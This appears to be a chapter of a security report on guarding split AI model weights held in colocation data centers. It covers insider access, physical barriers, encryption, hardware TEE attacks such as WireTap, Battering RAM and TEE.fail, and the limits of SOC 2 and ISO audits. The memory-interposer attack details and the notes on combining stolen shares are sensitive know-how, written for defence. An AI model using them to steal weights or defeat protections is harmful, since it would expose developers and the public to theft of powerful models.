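The danger comes from other data passing through the meet-me room. The hosts need fresh random numbers for every multiplication, and in that example someone else supplied them in shares. A tapper who intercepts both deliveries can work out that the first random number was 100. Adding 100 to 193 gives 293, which wraps to 37, the secret weight. The shares of the weights may also arrive by cable, where a tapper could intercept them. Encrypting every link, with the keys held in the servers, prevents both attacks with little overhead. But it doesn't protect a server from someone who can open it, so a technician at a share holder's rack is a greater worry than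 one in the meet-me room.

### Testing the barriers

Five parties might want to get past a barrier. An outsider has no right to be in the building. Another tenant has a badge and a reason to be in the hall. A technician regularly works in many cages. The administrator of the access system decides which badges open which doors. The fifth is the operator itself, acting as a company, perhaps under pressure from an owner or a government.

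Cage mesh keeps people out of the cage but may not stop a hand or a cable. Holly Grace Williams, a penetration tester (someone companies hire to try to break in), told the trade publication DCD that an attacker could rent space in the same building as the target. If a cage has exposed ports near the mesh, the attacker can probably plug a cable into them. She recommends solid cages with narrow mesh, and alarms that detect an open rack and check whether any of that tenant's staff are in the building. Mesh does little to stop the operator's technicians, who can get through the cage door and, at Equinix, also help install the mesh.

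Gaps above and below a cage's mesh mostly help other tenants get in. Many halls have a raised floor, with cables or cooling air under removable tiles, and cable trays overhead. If the mesh stops at the tiles or short of the ceiling, someone can go under or over it. Cologix forbids tenants to move floor tiles, but the rule doesn't physically stop them. NPSA suggests grilles where air ducts and cable runs enter, to make racks harder to reach.

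Locks delay people without keys, though Williams warns that attackers do pick locks and force cages open. The operator usually has a set of keys, so how well a lock stops a technician depends on who can use them. Digital Realty describes its procedures at 18 German data centers in 2023 in its *SOC 2 Report*, which includes an outside auditor's opinion. The company limits master keys to emergencies and to its security, engineering and site-management teams. Using a master key to bypass a card reader triggers an alert, which the company's own security staff investigate.

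Biometric readers check that the person at the door is the person the operator enrolled, so they work well against outsiders with stolen badges and tenants who share them. They don't check why the person came, so an enrolled technician can walk through. An administrator can also enrol someone new.

The two-person rule, which Equinix offers on private cages as a custom order, is more useful against a technician. The door opens only if two people with access present their credentials within a set time. Suppose 20 technicians can enter a cage, and each independently has a 1 in 500 chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is about 4%, and the chance that at least two are is about 0.07%. Those two would still have to find each other. These figures overstate the benefit, because an outsider who has bribed one technician can try to bribe a second. The rule also controls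 only entry, so the second person has to stay and watch.

Cameras do more to record what staff do than to prevent it, and their coverage depends on where they point. Equinix's standard camera in a private cage faces the door, while in shared spaces its cameras cover the entrances and aisles. This footage would show when a technician entered and left, but perhaps not what they did inside the server. Tenants can pay for views of particular rows or cabinets. A tenant in a shared cage can have a camera at the top of its cabinet, pointing straight down at whoever opens it. Equinix records the footage from all of these cameras.

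Footage also expires. Digital Realty keeps recordings from the German sites for at least 90 days. Copying a share removes nothing, so the tenant may have no reason to check the footage until long after it is gone.

Entry logs have a similar weakness. Equinix sells tenants a report of who entered their cage and a list of everyone whose card can open it, and a careful share holder should order both regularly, but Equinix compiles them. Digital Realty classifies access logs and footage at its German sites as data it does not report to customers unless an investigation requires it. Site managers or engineers there, not tenants, approve badges for the company's own staff and contractors. Outside auditors check some of this, but not on behalf of a single tenant with suspicions about a particular night.

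An accurate log still deters a technician, because it links the technician's name to the time of the theft. Logging deters an administrator less, because an administrator might be able to issue a badge in another person's name, and it does not deter an operator that decides to falsify its own records.

Escort rules apply mainly to visitors. Cologix requires a badge holder to accompany every visitor at all times, but badge holders can enter around the clock without notice. Another tenant's employee can therefore be in the shared hall at night with no escort. Equinix staff will take a visitor to the tenant's space and open the cage for free, but supervising the visitor during the work requires a separate Smart Hands order.

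Escorts are usually the operator's own staff or people the tenants have authorised. Nobody escorts the operator's technicians unless a tenant arranges it, for example by requiring approval for each entry and sending its own employee along. Few tenants will pay for that on every disk replacement.

Tamper-evident seals are stickers or tags that break visibly when someone opens a cabinet or moves a cable. They don't prevent access, but they can reveal tampering by anyone, including the operator, because they don't depend on the operator's systems. The tenant needs numbered seals that are hard to copy, a record of them kept elsewhere and a trusted person to check them. Equinix bans photography without its consent and offers to take the pictures itself, so a tenant that has the operator's remote-hands staff inspect the seals may be relying on the person who tampered with them. A legitimate repair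 also breaks the seal, so a technician who tampers during a repair can blame the broken seal on the repair.

The table gives my judgement of each barrier as the operator normally runs it. For seals, I assume the tenant's own people apply and inspect them.

| Barrier | Outsider | Another tenant | One technician | Access-system administrator | Operator as a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage mesh | Slows | Slows, unless ports are within reach | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
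| Closed floor and ceiling gaps | Slows | Slows | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Locks | Slows | Slows | Little effect if keys are on site | Little effect if the locks are electronic | No effect |
| Biometrics | Stops use of a stolen badge | Stops use of a borrowed badge | Ties entry to a name | Little effect, can enrol people | No effect |
| Cameras | Deters and records | Deters and records | Records entry, often not the work | Records, unless the administrator also controls video | No effect |
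| Entry logs | Records badge use | Records badge use | Deters | Weak, may be able to falsify entries | No effect |
| Escort rules | Stops wandering | Binds visitors, not badge holders | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tamper-evident seals | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals, except during a real job | Reveals | Reveals |

Seals are the only barrier with any effect in the last column. A barrier matters against the operator only if someone other than the operator checks it.

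### When the tenant runs its own perimeter

The holder of a weight share doesn't have to rely on the operator's barriers. CPNI's *The data hall*, guidance from the British agency that became NPSA, advises tenants to treat the edge of the area they control as their own perimeter. Tenants can run an access-control system independent of the data center's, or fit locks that record each opening and need no other infrastructure. CPNI also suggests putting cameras inside racks, sealing racks and cables, and having the tenant's own security team compare the access logs with its work permits. It recommends leaving the company's name off racks and uniforms, which makes it harder for an outsider or a cleaner to find the two cages that hold the shares.

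The main benefit is a second record of entry. If the tenant's lock shows an opening at 3:12 a.m. and the operator's report shows no entry, someone has bypassed or altered the operator's system. Neither record alone would reveal this. Together they restrain the technician and the administrator far better than anything in the table, because a thief would have to defeat two systems run by different companies.

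Operators limit how independent that perimeter can be. Cologix requires written approval from its local staff before a tenant installs its own locks or cameras. At Equinix, a device that a tenant adds alongside the standard system can't open the door by itself or override Equinix's controls. It also can't be a tenant-managed biometric reader, presumably because the tenant couldn't give Equinix a spare credential for it, as it could with a card reader. Equinix's site team makes any connection to the door hardware. Tenants can install their own cameras with approval, as long as the cameras film only the tenant's space.

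A tenant with a private cage can ask Equinix to remove all of its access devices, leaving only the tenant's. The tenant then takes responsibility for all access and any resulting delay. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency, so the tenant's system would record such an entry, but the tenant couldn't lawfully refuse it.

A tenant that secures its cage from far away can also lose access to it. In March 2020, as Covid spread, Equinix barred visitors, customers and their contractors from its data centers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, according to Data Center Frontier's *As COVID19 Crisis Intensifies, Equinix Limits Access to Some Data Centers*. Equinix offered free Smart Hands for business-critical work that would normally need a visit. The response was reasonable, but tenants that relied on their own people to inspect their cages had to do without those inspections while Equinix's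 staff kept working on site.

When weights are split between two tenants of the same colocation operator, a tenant-run perimeter helps because each share holder's guards and engineers can reach only one share, while the operator's staff can reach two. This protection fails if both share holders hire the same security contractor. For an ordinary tenant, a tenant-run perimeter mostly just replaces the operator's insiders with the tenant's own.

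Not every share holder needs a strong perimeter. In a 2-of-2 split, a thief who steals one share from a careless host cannot reconstruct the weights, so one well-guarded host is enough to protect them. In a k-of-n split, the weights are safe from the operator's staff as long as fewer than k of the hosts in its buildings are easy to steal from. A developer with two hosts in the same operator's building could focus on securing the more capable one, although relying on a single perimeter defeats much of the purpose of splitting the weights.

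### How the lease changes the answer

Whether a share holder can build such a perimeter depends largely on how much space it rents. In an Equinix shared cage, the only electronic access control available on a cabinet is Equinix's own card-and-PIN reader. With approval, the tenant can put a camera inside the cabinet, but it can't replace the lock system. By contrast, CPNI expects tenants with entire suites or halls to provide their own security.

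| What the tenant rents | Who controls the door | What the tenant can add | Why the operator's staff come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet in a shared cage | Operator | Seals, a camera inside the cabinet | Orders from any tenant in the cage, patrols, cleaning |
| Private cage | Operator, unless the tenant asks to take over | Its own readers, cameras and seals, with approval | The tenant's orders, maintenance, emergencies |
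| Suite or hall | Usually the tenant | A full second perimeter, with its own guards | Power, cooling and fire systems, emergencies |
| Whole building or shell | Tenant, subject to the lease | Nearly anything | Inspections, and any plant the operator still runs |

The legal form of the contract also matters. In English and American law, a lease generally gives the tenant exclusive possession of the space, while a licence only gives permission to use it. Equinix refers to its customers' cages as licensed space. A lease is a better starting point for a share holder that wants to keep people out, but leases usually give the landlord rights of entry too, and the negotiated terms matter more than what the contract is called.

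Building design also affects how often staff need to enter the data hall. CPNI tells tenants to ask whether the cooling and power equipment is outside the hall, because then the people who maintain it have no reason to walk among the racks. The time to ask is before signing, since moving the equipment later is hardly practical.

A large tenant can also keep its own engineers on site, which NPSA notes data-center clients often do. A share holder with engineers in the building can replace its own failed disks without placing a remote-hands order. It can then require approval for every entry with little disruption, because the operator's staff rarely need to come in. Keeping engineers on site would be expensive for a neocloud with six racks in a distant city, so it will probably let the operator's technician in.

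## What could someone at the rack take from a share holder?

Someone at the rack could take a share holder's entire share if the disks are unencrypted, and mostly unreadable data if they are encrypted. Neither theft yields the weights, because one share alone reveals nothing. But the same person may also be able to steal from another share holder's rack.

### How big a share is

Protocols for computing on shares commonly use 64-bit numbers, which take eight bytes each, so one share of a model with a trillion weights is 8 terabytes. Server drives often hold 7.68 or 15.36 terabytes, so the share fits on one of the larger drives or two of the smaller. A replicated 2-of-3 split doubles the amount to 16 terabytes per host.

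RAND (2024), an American research organisation, says in its report on protecting model weights that their size helps defenders, because copying terabytes is easier to notice or prevent. It suggests safeguards such as a server that sends out only 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, copying out an 8-terabyte share would take about 2,300 years. But the limit applies to network connections, and someone at the rack could carry out a drive in a pocket.

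A thief may not need all 8 terabytes either. The 64 bits leave room for the large intermediate results of multiplication, but the weight itself needs far fewer. Suppose the hosts in the earlier example had counted modulo 65,536 instead of 256 and split the weight of 37 into 51,400 and 14,173. These add up to 65,573, which wraps to 37. The remainders after dividing each share by 256 are 200 and 93, the original shares, which still add up to 37 modulo 256. So with additive shares, a thief who expects to get both can discard most of each. Keeping 16 bits per weight would reduce the 8 terabytes to 2.

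The developer can generate host A's share of random numbers from a 32-byte key, so that A stores only the key and recreates the share when needed, while host B stores the full 8 terabytes. This saves a lot of copying, but a thief at host A then needs to take only the 32 bytes. The secrecy of the weights also depends on the strength of the method that expands the key, an assumption that truly random shares don't require.

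### On disk

A technician who replaces a failed drive leaves with the old one. If the host didn't encrypt it, the drive may still contain a full share, or part of one if the server spreads its data over several drives. RAND notes that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities because of the way many large models are built.

Encryption mostly prevents a technician from getting a share off a failed drive, if the host turned it on before the drive failed. A broken drive often can't be erased afterward. With encryption on, the technician has only encrypted data, which would decrypt to a share that itself looks random. RAND lists discarded storage devices as an easy and low-risk way for attackers to get data. It asks even fairly modest security programmes to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a dedicated key-management system.

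Many servers keep the disk key in a chip on the motherboard and unlock their own disks at start-up, so that they can restart without anyone typing a password. This protects the data well if someone steals a drive, but less well if they steal the whole server. The thief still faces a login screen, but by then the server has unlocked its disks and has the key in memory. If the server instead has to fetch its key over the network, the host can block the request once it notices that the server is gone.

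A host can also keep the share off the disks at the rack and load it over the network at each start. Over a 100-gigabit connection, loading 8 terabytes takes about 11 minutes.

RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop someone with physical access, who can install something and wait for a legitimate user to log in. RAND's examples include a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer, and attackers who posed as night janitors to install keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. A share holder can reduce this risk by disabling unused ports and never typing passwords at the rack, including through the operator's remote-console laptop.

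### In memory

A server's ordinary memory is in removable modules next to the processor. Disk encryption doesn't protect the data in them, because the processor has to work on decrypted data. The modules lose their contents soon after the power goes off, but more slowly when cold. RAND describes attacks in which someone freezes the modules and reads what remains.

A memory module might contain a few hundred gigabytes of the share, but it might also contain something smaller and more valuable, such as the key to the disks or to the encrypted link with the other host. Many recent server processors can encrypt everything they write to memory with a key that never leaves the chip. With this feature on, someone who freezes and removes a module gets only scrambled data. The host has to make sure it is on.

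The accelerators, usually GPUs, must hold the share in their own memory while they compute. An 8-terabyte share needs 28 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, which takes four eight-GPU servers. Someone at one server would therefore find about a quarter of the share.

That quarter is hard to reach without a login. In these GPUs the memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no module to pull out, and it loses its contents when the power is cut. A technician who removes a faulty GPU for repair therefore takes no weights with it. RAND cites a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data another had left in GPU memory, but exploiting it requires running a program on the machine.

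### On the cable

The hosts' messages are already masked. If the hosts also encrypt the link, someone tapping it sees only how much traffic passes and when, which shows how busy the service is.

If the links are encrypted, a thief needs the link keys, which the servers store, to read the traffic. A thief who gets host A's link key from its memory can read what host B sends to A, but A already receives those messages and learns nothing about the weights from them. To unmask them, the thief would also need B's shares of the random numbers that the hosts use for multiplication, and those should reach B over a different link with a different key.

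### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a set of processor features that encrypts a running program's memory and shields it from the machine's administrator. Intel's SGX protects a single program by running it in a protected area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs.

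A share holder would use a TEE. The developer sends the share encrypted, and the processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, that it is genuine and has loaded the agreed program. The developer checks the signature and only then releases the decryption key, directly into the TEE. If everything works, neither the host's administrators nor the operator's technicians ever see the decrypted share.

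RAND requires the use of a trusted execution environment (TEE) at the fourth of its five security levels, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups. The TEE must resist physical attacks, generate and keep the key for the weights itself, and run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. RAND reports that the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was the right next step. It also noted that TEEs for GPUs did not protect against physical attacks when it wrote the report in 2024.

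Physical access weakens TEEs mainly because of how they encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same output until the key changes. Someone watching the traffic can't decrypt it directly but can recognise repeats. If a program's memory traffic depends on a secret, and only a few values are possible at each step, the repeats can reveal the secret piece by piece.

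Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption on every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, whose attack on the newer design is described below, explain that Intel stopped doing so to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The old limit would be far too small for split weights, since an 8-terabyte share is more than 15,000 times larger.

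### Three attacks from autumn 2025

Researchers published three attacks on server TEEs within a few weeks of each other. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already used one to learn which memory addresses a protected program was reading, and had named employees of cloud providers among the likely attackers. That kind of equipment cost about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), but the new attacks are far cheaper.

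WireTap, a device built by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively monitors traffic on DDR4 memory, an older type that many servers still use. The researchers used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine whose status was fully trusted. They told The Hacker News (2025) that the device is cheap and easy to build with basic electrical tools. The extraction took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

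Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack on DDR4 servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer it uses costs $50 and behaves normally while the server starts up and runs its checks. The interposer later redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) say in a conference talk that the attack let them read and write protected SGX memory in plaintext and extract the key that underlies SGX attestation. On AMD machines, they forged attestation reports and planted lasting backdoors in protected virtual machines.

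TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, including the WireTap group, extends the passive method to DDR5, the memory type in newer servers. They built their device for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and used it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. They extracted the key used to prove a machine's identity from a fully trusted Intel system, which let them sign false attestations for SGX and TDX. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside an AMD-protected virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the software that manages virtual machines.

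| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs affected | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Low, with second-hand parts | $50 for the interposer | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Watches memory traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Watches memory traffic |
| Result | Attestation key | Plain access to SGX memory, SGX attestation key, forged AMD reports | Intel attestation key, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

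The two passive attacks would struggle to read a share directly. *TEE.fail* (2025), an Intel security announcement, describes the method as building a dictionary that matches scrambled memory to "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. A share, however, looks random. Memory encryption of this kind works on 16 bytes at a time, enough for two 64-bit numbers. Two random 64-bit numbers have about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible combinations, too many for any dictionary to cover.

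A thief would try to steal the keys. Similarly, RAND reports that many experts think attacks using leaked signals such as power use are too slow to extract a full set of weights, but that these attacks can extract a key that unlocks the weights. With a stolen attestation key, a thief can pass off their own computer as a genuine, protected machine. If the developer releases decryption keys to any machine with a valid attestation, it may send the thief the key for the share.

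This also undermines protection for GPUs. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads with no TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by using an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer. The weakness was in the Intel processor's attestation, which was supposed to show that the rest of the machine could be trusted.

### What a technician has and lacks

A colocation technician easily meets the requirement of physical access. According to KU Leuven's announcement of Battering RAM (2025), data-center maintenance staff are one possible route to the server's motherboard, and the attack leaves no trace. That presumably refers to the server's own records, since a broken seal could still expose the thief. Equinix also lists replacing memory modules among its ordinary remote-hands jobs, so a technician may have a legitimate reason to open the right part of the machine.

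The technician normally lacks control of the operating system, which Chuang and colleagues needed. Their device could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, so they modified the core of the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also used software to force the data out of the processor's internal storage and to control the protected program's execution. WireTap also involved taking control of the SGX enclave, SC Media reports. Battering RAM's interposer only changes where data goes, so someone presumably still has to run software on the server to make use of it.

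TEE researchers assume an attacker has this level of control, because TEEs are supposed to protect a program from the company that runs the machine. The share holder's own employees could have both the administrator's password and a key to the cage. The colocation operator's technicians have only physical access, so they would need either a partner, such as a dishonest administrator at the share holder or a hacker who has broken into its network, or a login, which they could try to get by planting one of the devices that RAND describes.

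An operator that sells a share holder a managed service, such as Equinix's private cloud, has both physical and administrative access. A TEE is meant to protect the share in this situation, but here a single company is in a position to attack it.

### Why the manufacturers won't fix it soon

Intel confirmed in its security announcement that it still doesn't promise to protect against physical attacks of this type, and Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position. SC Media reported that neither company plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

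The manufacturers have a reasonable case, because they designed server TEEs for data centers and relied on the operator for physical security. Intel advises anyone who depends on a TEE to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and notes that owners can help by showing which machines are theirs. (Proofs of a machine's location are discussed later.) But this advice is of limited use to a share holder in a colocation building. The holder might adopt a TEE because it doesn't fully trust the operator's staff, while the TEE's manufacturer assumes that the building is secure.

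The prospects for a hardware fix had not improved much by late 2026. *TEE Anchor*, published in September, concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic, partly because the stronger encryption in the old SGX slowed machines down. It notes that an attacker still has to install an interposer on the specific machine, which rules out remote attackers. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), AMD has introduced some mitigations selectively. Recent Intel server processors also have an optional integrity check that adds some protection against the redirection that Battering RAM uses.

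*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes an attack that used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. A technician without a login gains little from this attack, but an administrator or a remote intruder could use it. A developer who relies on attestation should therefore ask which processors its share holders use.

Nvidia says its Vera Rubin generation extends Confidential Computing to a full rack, including the links between chips. This should make it harder to read data from cables inside the rack. It is less clear whether the attestation would remain reliable if someone attached a device to the main processor's memory, and independent researchers would have to test that.

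### RAND's standard for the room

RAND's advice doesn't rely on TEEs alone. Its five levels also set out how to guard the machines that store the weights:

- At level three, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, the AI company or a high-end security firm handles physical security, and not the building's owner. Staff check the premises for intruders frequently, for example hourly, and search for unauthorised devices about once a month.
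- At level four, the weights have a room to themselves. No one may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the machines, and no individual or pair can reach them without further approval.
- At level five, which RAND did not consider achievable in 2024, nobody works on the machines alone, and staff inspect them often for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices.

An ordinary cage in a shared hall fails level three if the operator provides the guards, and it fails level four because other tenants' machines are in the same room. A two-person lock on the cage isn't enough for level four, since two people could still get in.

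RAND wrote these levels for complete weights. A single share is much less useful to a thief, so a moderate level of protection could be enough for each share holder, unless one operator's staff can reach k shares. Those staff would then be in about the same position as people guarding a complete copy, and the developer should compare the operator's buildings with the standard for complete weights.

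### One visit and k visits

How much a thief gains depends on how each share holder sets up its servers. The table assumes a thief with physical access but no login, and a k-of-n split in which k shares are enough to rebuild the weights.

| What the share holder does | One visit to one holder | Visits to k such holders |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the disks unencrypted | A full share, which looks random | The weights |
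| Encrypts the disks, but servers unlock them on their own | Scrambled data from a drive, possibly the share from a stolen server | Possibly the weights, if nobody reacts to the missing servers |
| Encrypts the disks and keeps the key elsewhere | Scrambled data, plus keys and parts of the share if the thief can read memory | The weights only if the thief can read enough memory at each holder |
| Also runs the share inside a TEE | Scrambled data, unless the thief also controls the server's software | The weights only if the thief also controls the software at each holder |

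A single visit might reveal something about the weights in one case, when the protocol guarantees secrecy only if every host follows the agreed steps. Many of the faster protocols have this limit. A thief who plants a backdoor at host A could make it send false messages and might learn something from how the results change. Battering RAM showed that a backdoor can be planted on protected AMD machines. Some protocols detect this kind of cheating, but they need more computation and more messages.

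Good encryption also makes the risks at two hosts more independent when they share an operator. Suppose, as before, that there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a thief at the operator can reach both hosts' servers. If both hosts leave their disks unencrypted, the chance of losing the weights is also 1 in 100. If both use encrypted disks and TEEs, the thief must also gain control of the software at each host. If the chance of doing so is 1 in 20 per host, and those chances are independent, the risk falls to 1 in 40,000. If only one host takes these precautions, it is 1 in 2,000. These numbers are invented, and a single flaw could compromise both hosts if they use the same remote-management software. But hosts can make the operator's physical access much less useful by keeping their administrators and software separate.

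A thief who gets both shares needs no special skill to combine them, because the shares only have to be added together. Reading 8 terabytes at 5 gigabytes per second takes about 27 minutes. The thefts can also be months apart, since a drive taken in January works with one taken in December if both shares come from the same split and the share holders haven't replaced them in the meantime.

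## What do audits and certificates establish?

An audit can establish that a colocation operator followed its own access procedures in the cases the auditor checked, but not that its staff are unable to reach two share holders' machines. The procedures usually allow that access, so a technician approved to enter both cages breaks no rule until they steal the shares.

### What a SOC 2 auditor does

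In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, meaning the procedures and devices that keep its systems secure. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

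Criterion CC6.4 requires the company to restrict physical access to data centers and similar places to authorised people. The AICPA's guidance adds that companies would normally approve access before granting it, remove it when someone no longer needs it, and review who has it from time to time. Each operator writes its own specific controls, so one might promise to cancel the badge of someone who leaves within a day and another within a week, and both could pass.

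Suppose an operator has promised to cancel badges within a day of someone leaving. The auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the audit period, preferably from the personnel department, because the badge system might not show departures that nobody reported. For a sample of these people, the auditor compares their last day with the date their badge stopped working. For new badges, the auditor checks that a manager approved them. If the operator reviews its access list quarterly, the auditor might ask for evidence from two of the four quarters. The auditor usually also visits some sites to see whether the doors, cameras and guards match the operator's description.

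Auditors commonly sample about 25 entries from a large list. If 200 people left during the year and four of their badges still work, a random sample of 25 has a 42% chance of including at least one of the four. The chance is 75% with ten such badges and 94% with twenty. Sampling will therefore probably catch an operator that often fails to cancel badges, but it can easily miss a rare lapse, even though one working badge is enough for a thief.

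When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception, and the operator can add an explanation. The auditor's overall opinion can still be "unqualified" (clean) if the auditor thinks the operator met the criterion despite the exception. A developer who reads only the opinion at the front of the report could miss an exception such as a badge that worked for three weeks after its owner left, so the tables of test results at the back deserve more attention.

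SOC 2 reports are meant for the operator, its customers and others who know enough to interpret them. Operators usually provide them under a confidentiality agreement, though some become public, as Digital Realty's report on its German sites did. A shorter version, called SOC 3, is open to everyone but leaves out the tests. An AI developer may not be able to get the full report, because it is the share holder's customer rather than the operator's, and the share holder may have no right to pass the report on.

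The report also covers only a past period. If that period ended in September and a developer reads the report in March, the operator may supply an unaudited "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since September.

### ISO 27001 and the card standard

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, 14 of them physical, including entry controls, monitoring of the premises and rules for working in secure areas. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and has to justify leaving any out. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the two years between full audits.

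An operator with many similar sites can get one certificate for all of them without an auditor visiting each one. Under the usual rule, the first audit covers the head office and about the square root of the number of sites, so five out of 25. The customer typically sees a page or two naming the organisation and the scope, with no test results.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is much more specific. It applies to companies that handle card data, and its ninth requirement covers physical access. These companies must monitor each person's entry to sensitive areas with cameras, access-control systems or both, compare the records with other entries, and normally keep them for at least three months. They must grant access according to each person's job, revoke it immediately when the person leaves the job, and escort visitors at all times.

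| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Accounting firm | Certification body | Assessor qualified by the card industry |
| Main subject | Controls the company chose to meet general criteria | How the company manages security risks | Fixed list of requirements |
| Time covered | A stated period | Three-year certificate with annual audits | Annual assessment |
| Evidence on physical access | Tests of samples, with exceptions | Audit of selected controls and sites | Checks against detailed entry rules |
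| What a customer usually gets | Full report, under confidentiality | Certificate | Signed summary of compliance |

For a share holder, the SOC 2 report is the most informative of the three, because it describes what the auditor tested and what went wrong. PCI has the strictest rules, but they don't cover model weights, which aren't card data. A share holder still benefits if its cage is in a hall that the operator runs to the PCI standard. Granting access by job does little to reduce the risk from a common operator, though, because a remote-hands technician's job is to work in many tenants' cages.

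### How a host's report leaves out its operator

A share holder that rents a cage doesn't control the building, so its SOC 2 report has to account for the operator. Under the inclusive method, the report also covers the operator's controls, and the operator has to cooperate with the share holder's auditor. Under the far more common carve-out method, the report names the operator and the services it provides but excludes the operator's controls. The report lists the controls that the share holder assumes the operator has, such as guards and badge checks, and the reader has to look for them in the operator's own report.

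The share holder still has to supervise its suppliers. Often this means that an employee reads the operator's report once a year and records having read it. The share holder's auditor then checks that this review took place, but only the operator's auditor inspects the site's physical security.

The operator's report also depends on controls that tenants are expected to run, which the AICPA calls complementary user entity controls. Tenants may be expected, for example, to keep their lists of authorised people up to date. If a share holder forgets to remove a former engineer from its list and that person orders remote hands, the operator's controls have still worked as described, so its report can be clean. The share holder's report can also be clean if its auditor didn't sample that engineer.

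Carve-outs can also occur at more than one level. If a share holder uses a hall that Equinix rents from Digital Realty, its report may carve out Equinix, and Equinix's report may carve out Digital Realty. The developer would then need a third report that covers Digital Realty.

### Two clean reports, one set of doors

Suppose hosts A and B rent cages from the same operator, and each gives the developer a SOC 2 Type II report with no exceptions, written by a different accounting firm. Each auditor tested its client's passwords, staff screening and backups, but carved out the building's physical security and referred to the operator's report. The developer has clean reports from two firms, but both rely on the same audit of the doors by a third firm.

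A clean audit report can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one operator in ten has a serious flaw in how it controls badges, and that an audit finds such a flaw 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 operators, 100 have the flaw and auditors catch 60 of them. Of the 940 operators with clean reports, 40 still have the flaw, or about 4.3%.

The second host's report adds no information about the building, so the risk is still 4.3%. A developer who treated the two hosts' reports as separate audits of the building would underestimate the risk at 1.7%, or 16 in 916, because only 16 of the 100 flawed operators would get past two separate audits.

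If A and B used different operators with independent flaws and independent audits, the chance that both had a badge flaw despite clean reports would be 4.3% of 4.3%, or about 1 in 550. With a common operator, it is about 1 in 23. A developer can find out which case applies in a few minutes by looking up the carved-out company in each host's report. It should also check that the operator's report covers the specific buildings the hosts use, since operators may leave out new or recently acquired sites.

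### Who can enter both cages?

No standard report identifies the people who could enter both share holders' spaces, which is the most important information for split weights. Auditors check whether each person's access was approved and whether the operator reviewed it. They don't normally compare two tenants' access lists, because it is normal under the criteria for one technician to serve both.

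Suppose 42 of the operator's people can open A's cage, 38 can open B's, and 35 can open both. If a manager approved every name and the site team reviewed both access lists each quarter, an auditor would find no exceptions. An efficient operator may have more overlap than a badly run one, because it covers the building day and night with a small, well-trained team.

It is easy to check whether the same people can open two cages. Two holders of weight shares at Equinix could each order the list of people whose cards open their cage and let the developer compare the lists. Confidentiality might prevent this, since the holders may not want to reveal where their cages are and the operator may object to sharing its employees' names. An accounting firm could instead make the comparison in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client specifies the tests and the accountant reports the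 results without giving an opinion. The operator would have to agree to this.

Such a list would still be incomplete, because it would omit people with master keys and administrators who can issue badges, and it would change whenever someone joined or left. But a developer that knew 35 people could enter both cages would understand its risk much better than one that had only clean audit reports.

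### When the certificate is false

Everything so far assumes that the auditor exists and did the work. The US government alleged that neither was true for a data center in Beltsville, Maryland, that the information technology company AiNET ran for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC paid about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018, according to the US Department of Justice. According to the indictment, AiNET's chief executive, Deepak Jain, created an entity called Uptime Council and drafted its letters certifying the data center as Tier IV, the highest rating for reliability, availability and security. The name resembles that of the Uptime Institute, which does certify data centers.

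A grand jury indicted Jain in 2024 on six counts of major fraud and one of making false statements. The case ended without a trial. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), which doesn't name him, reports that a deferred prosecution agreement reached the court on 21 January 2026. The agreement requires $1 million in restitution, a $500,000 penalty and 150 hours of community service. Prosecutors normally drop the charges if the defendant keeps to such an agreement, so it isn't a conviction. NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims* reports that Jain also agreed in August 2026 to pay $1.8 million to resolve the government's claims over the false certification.

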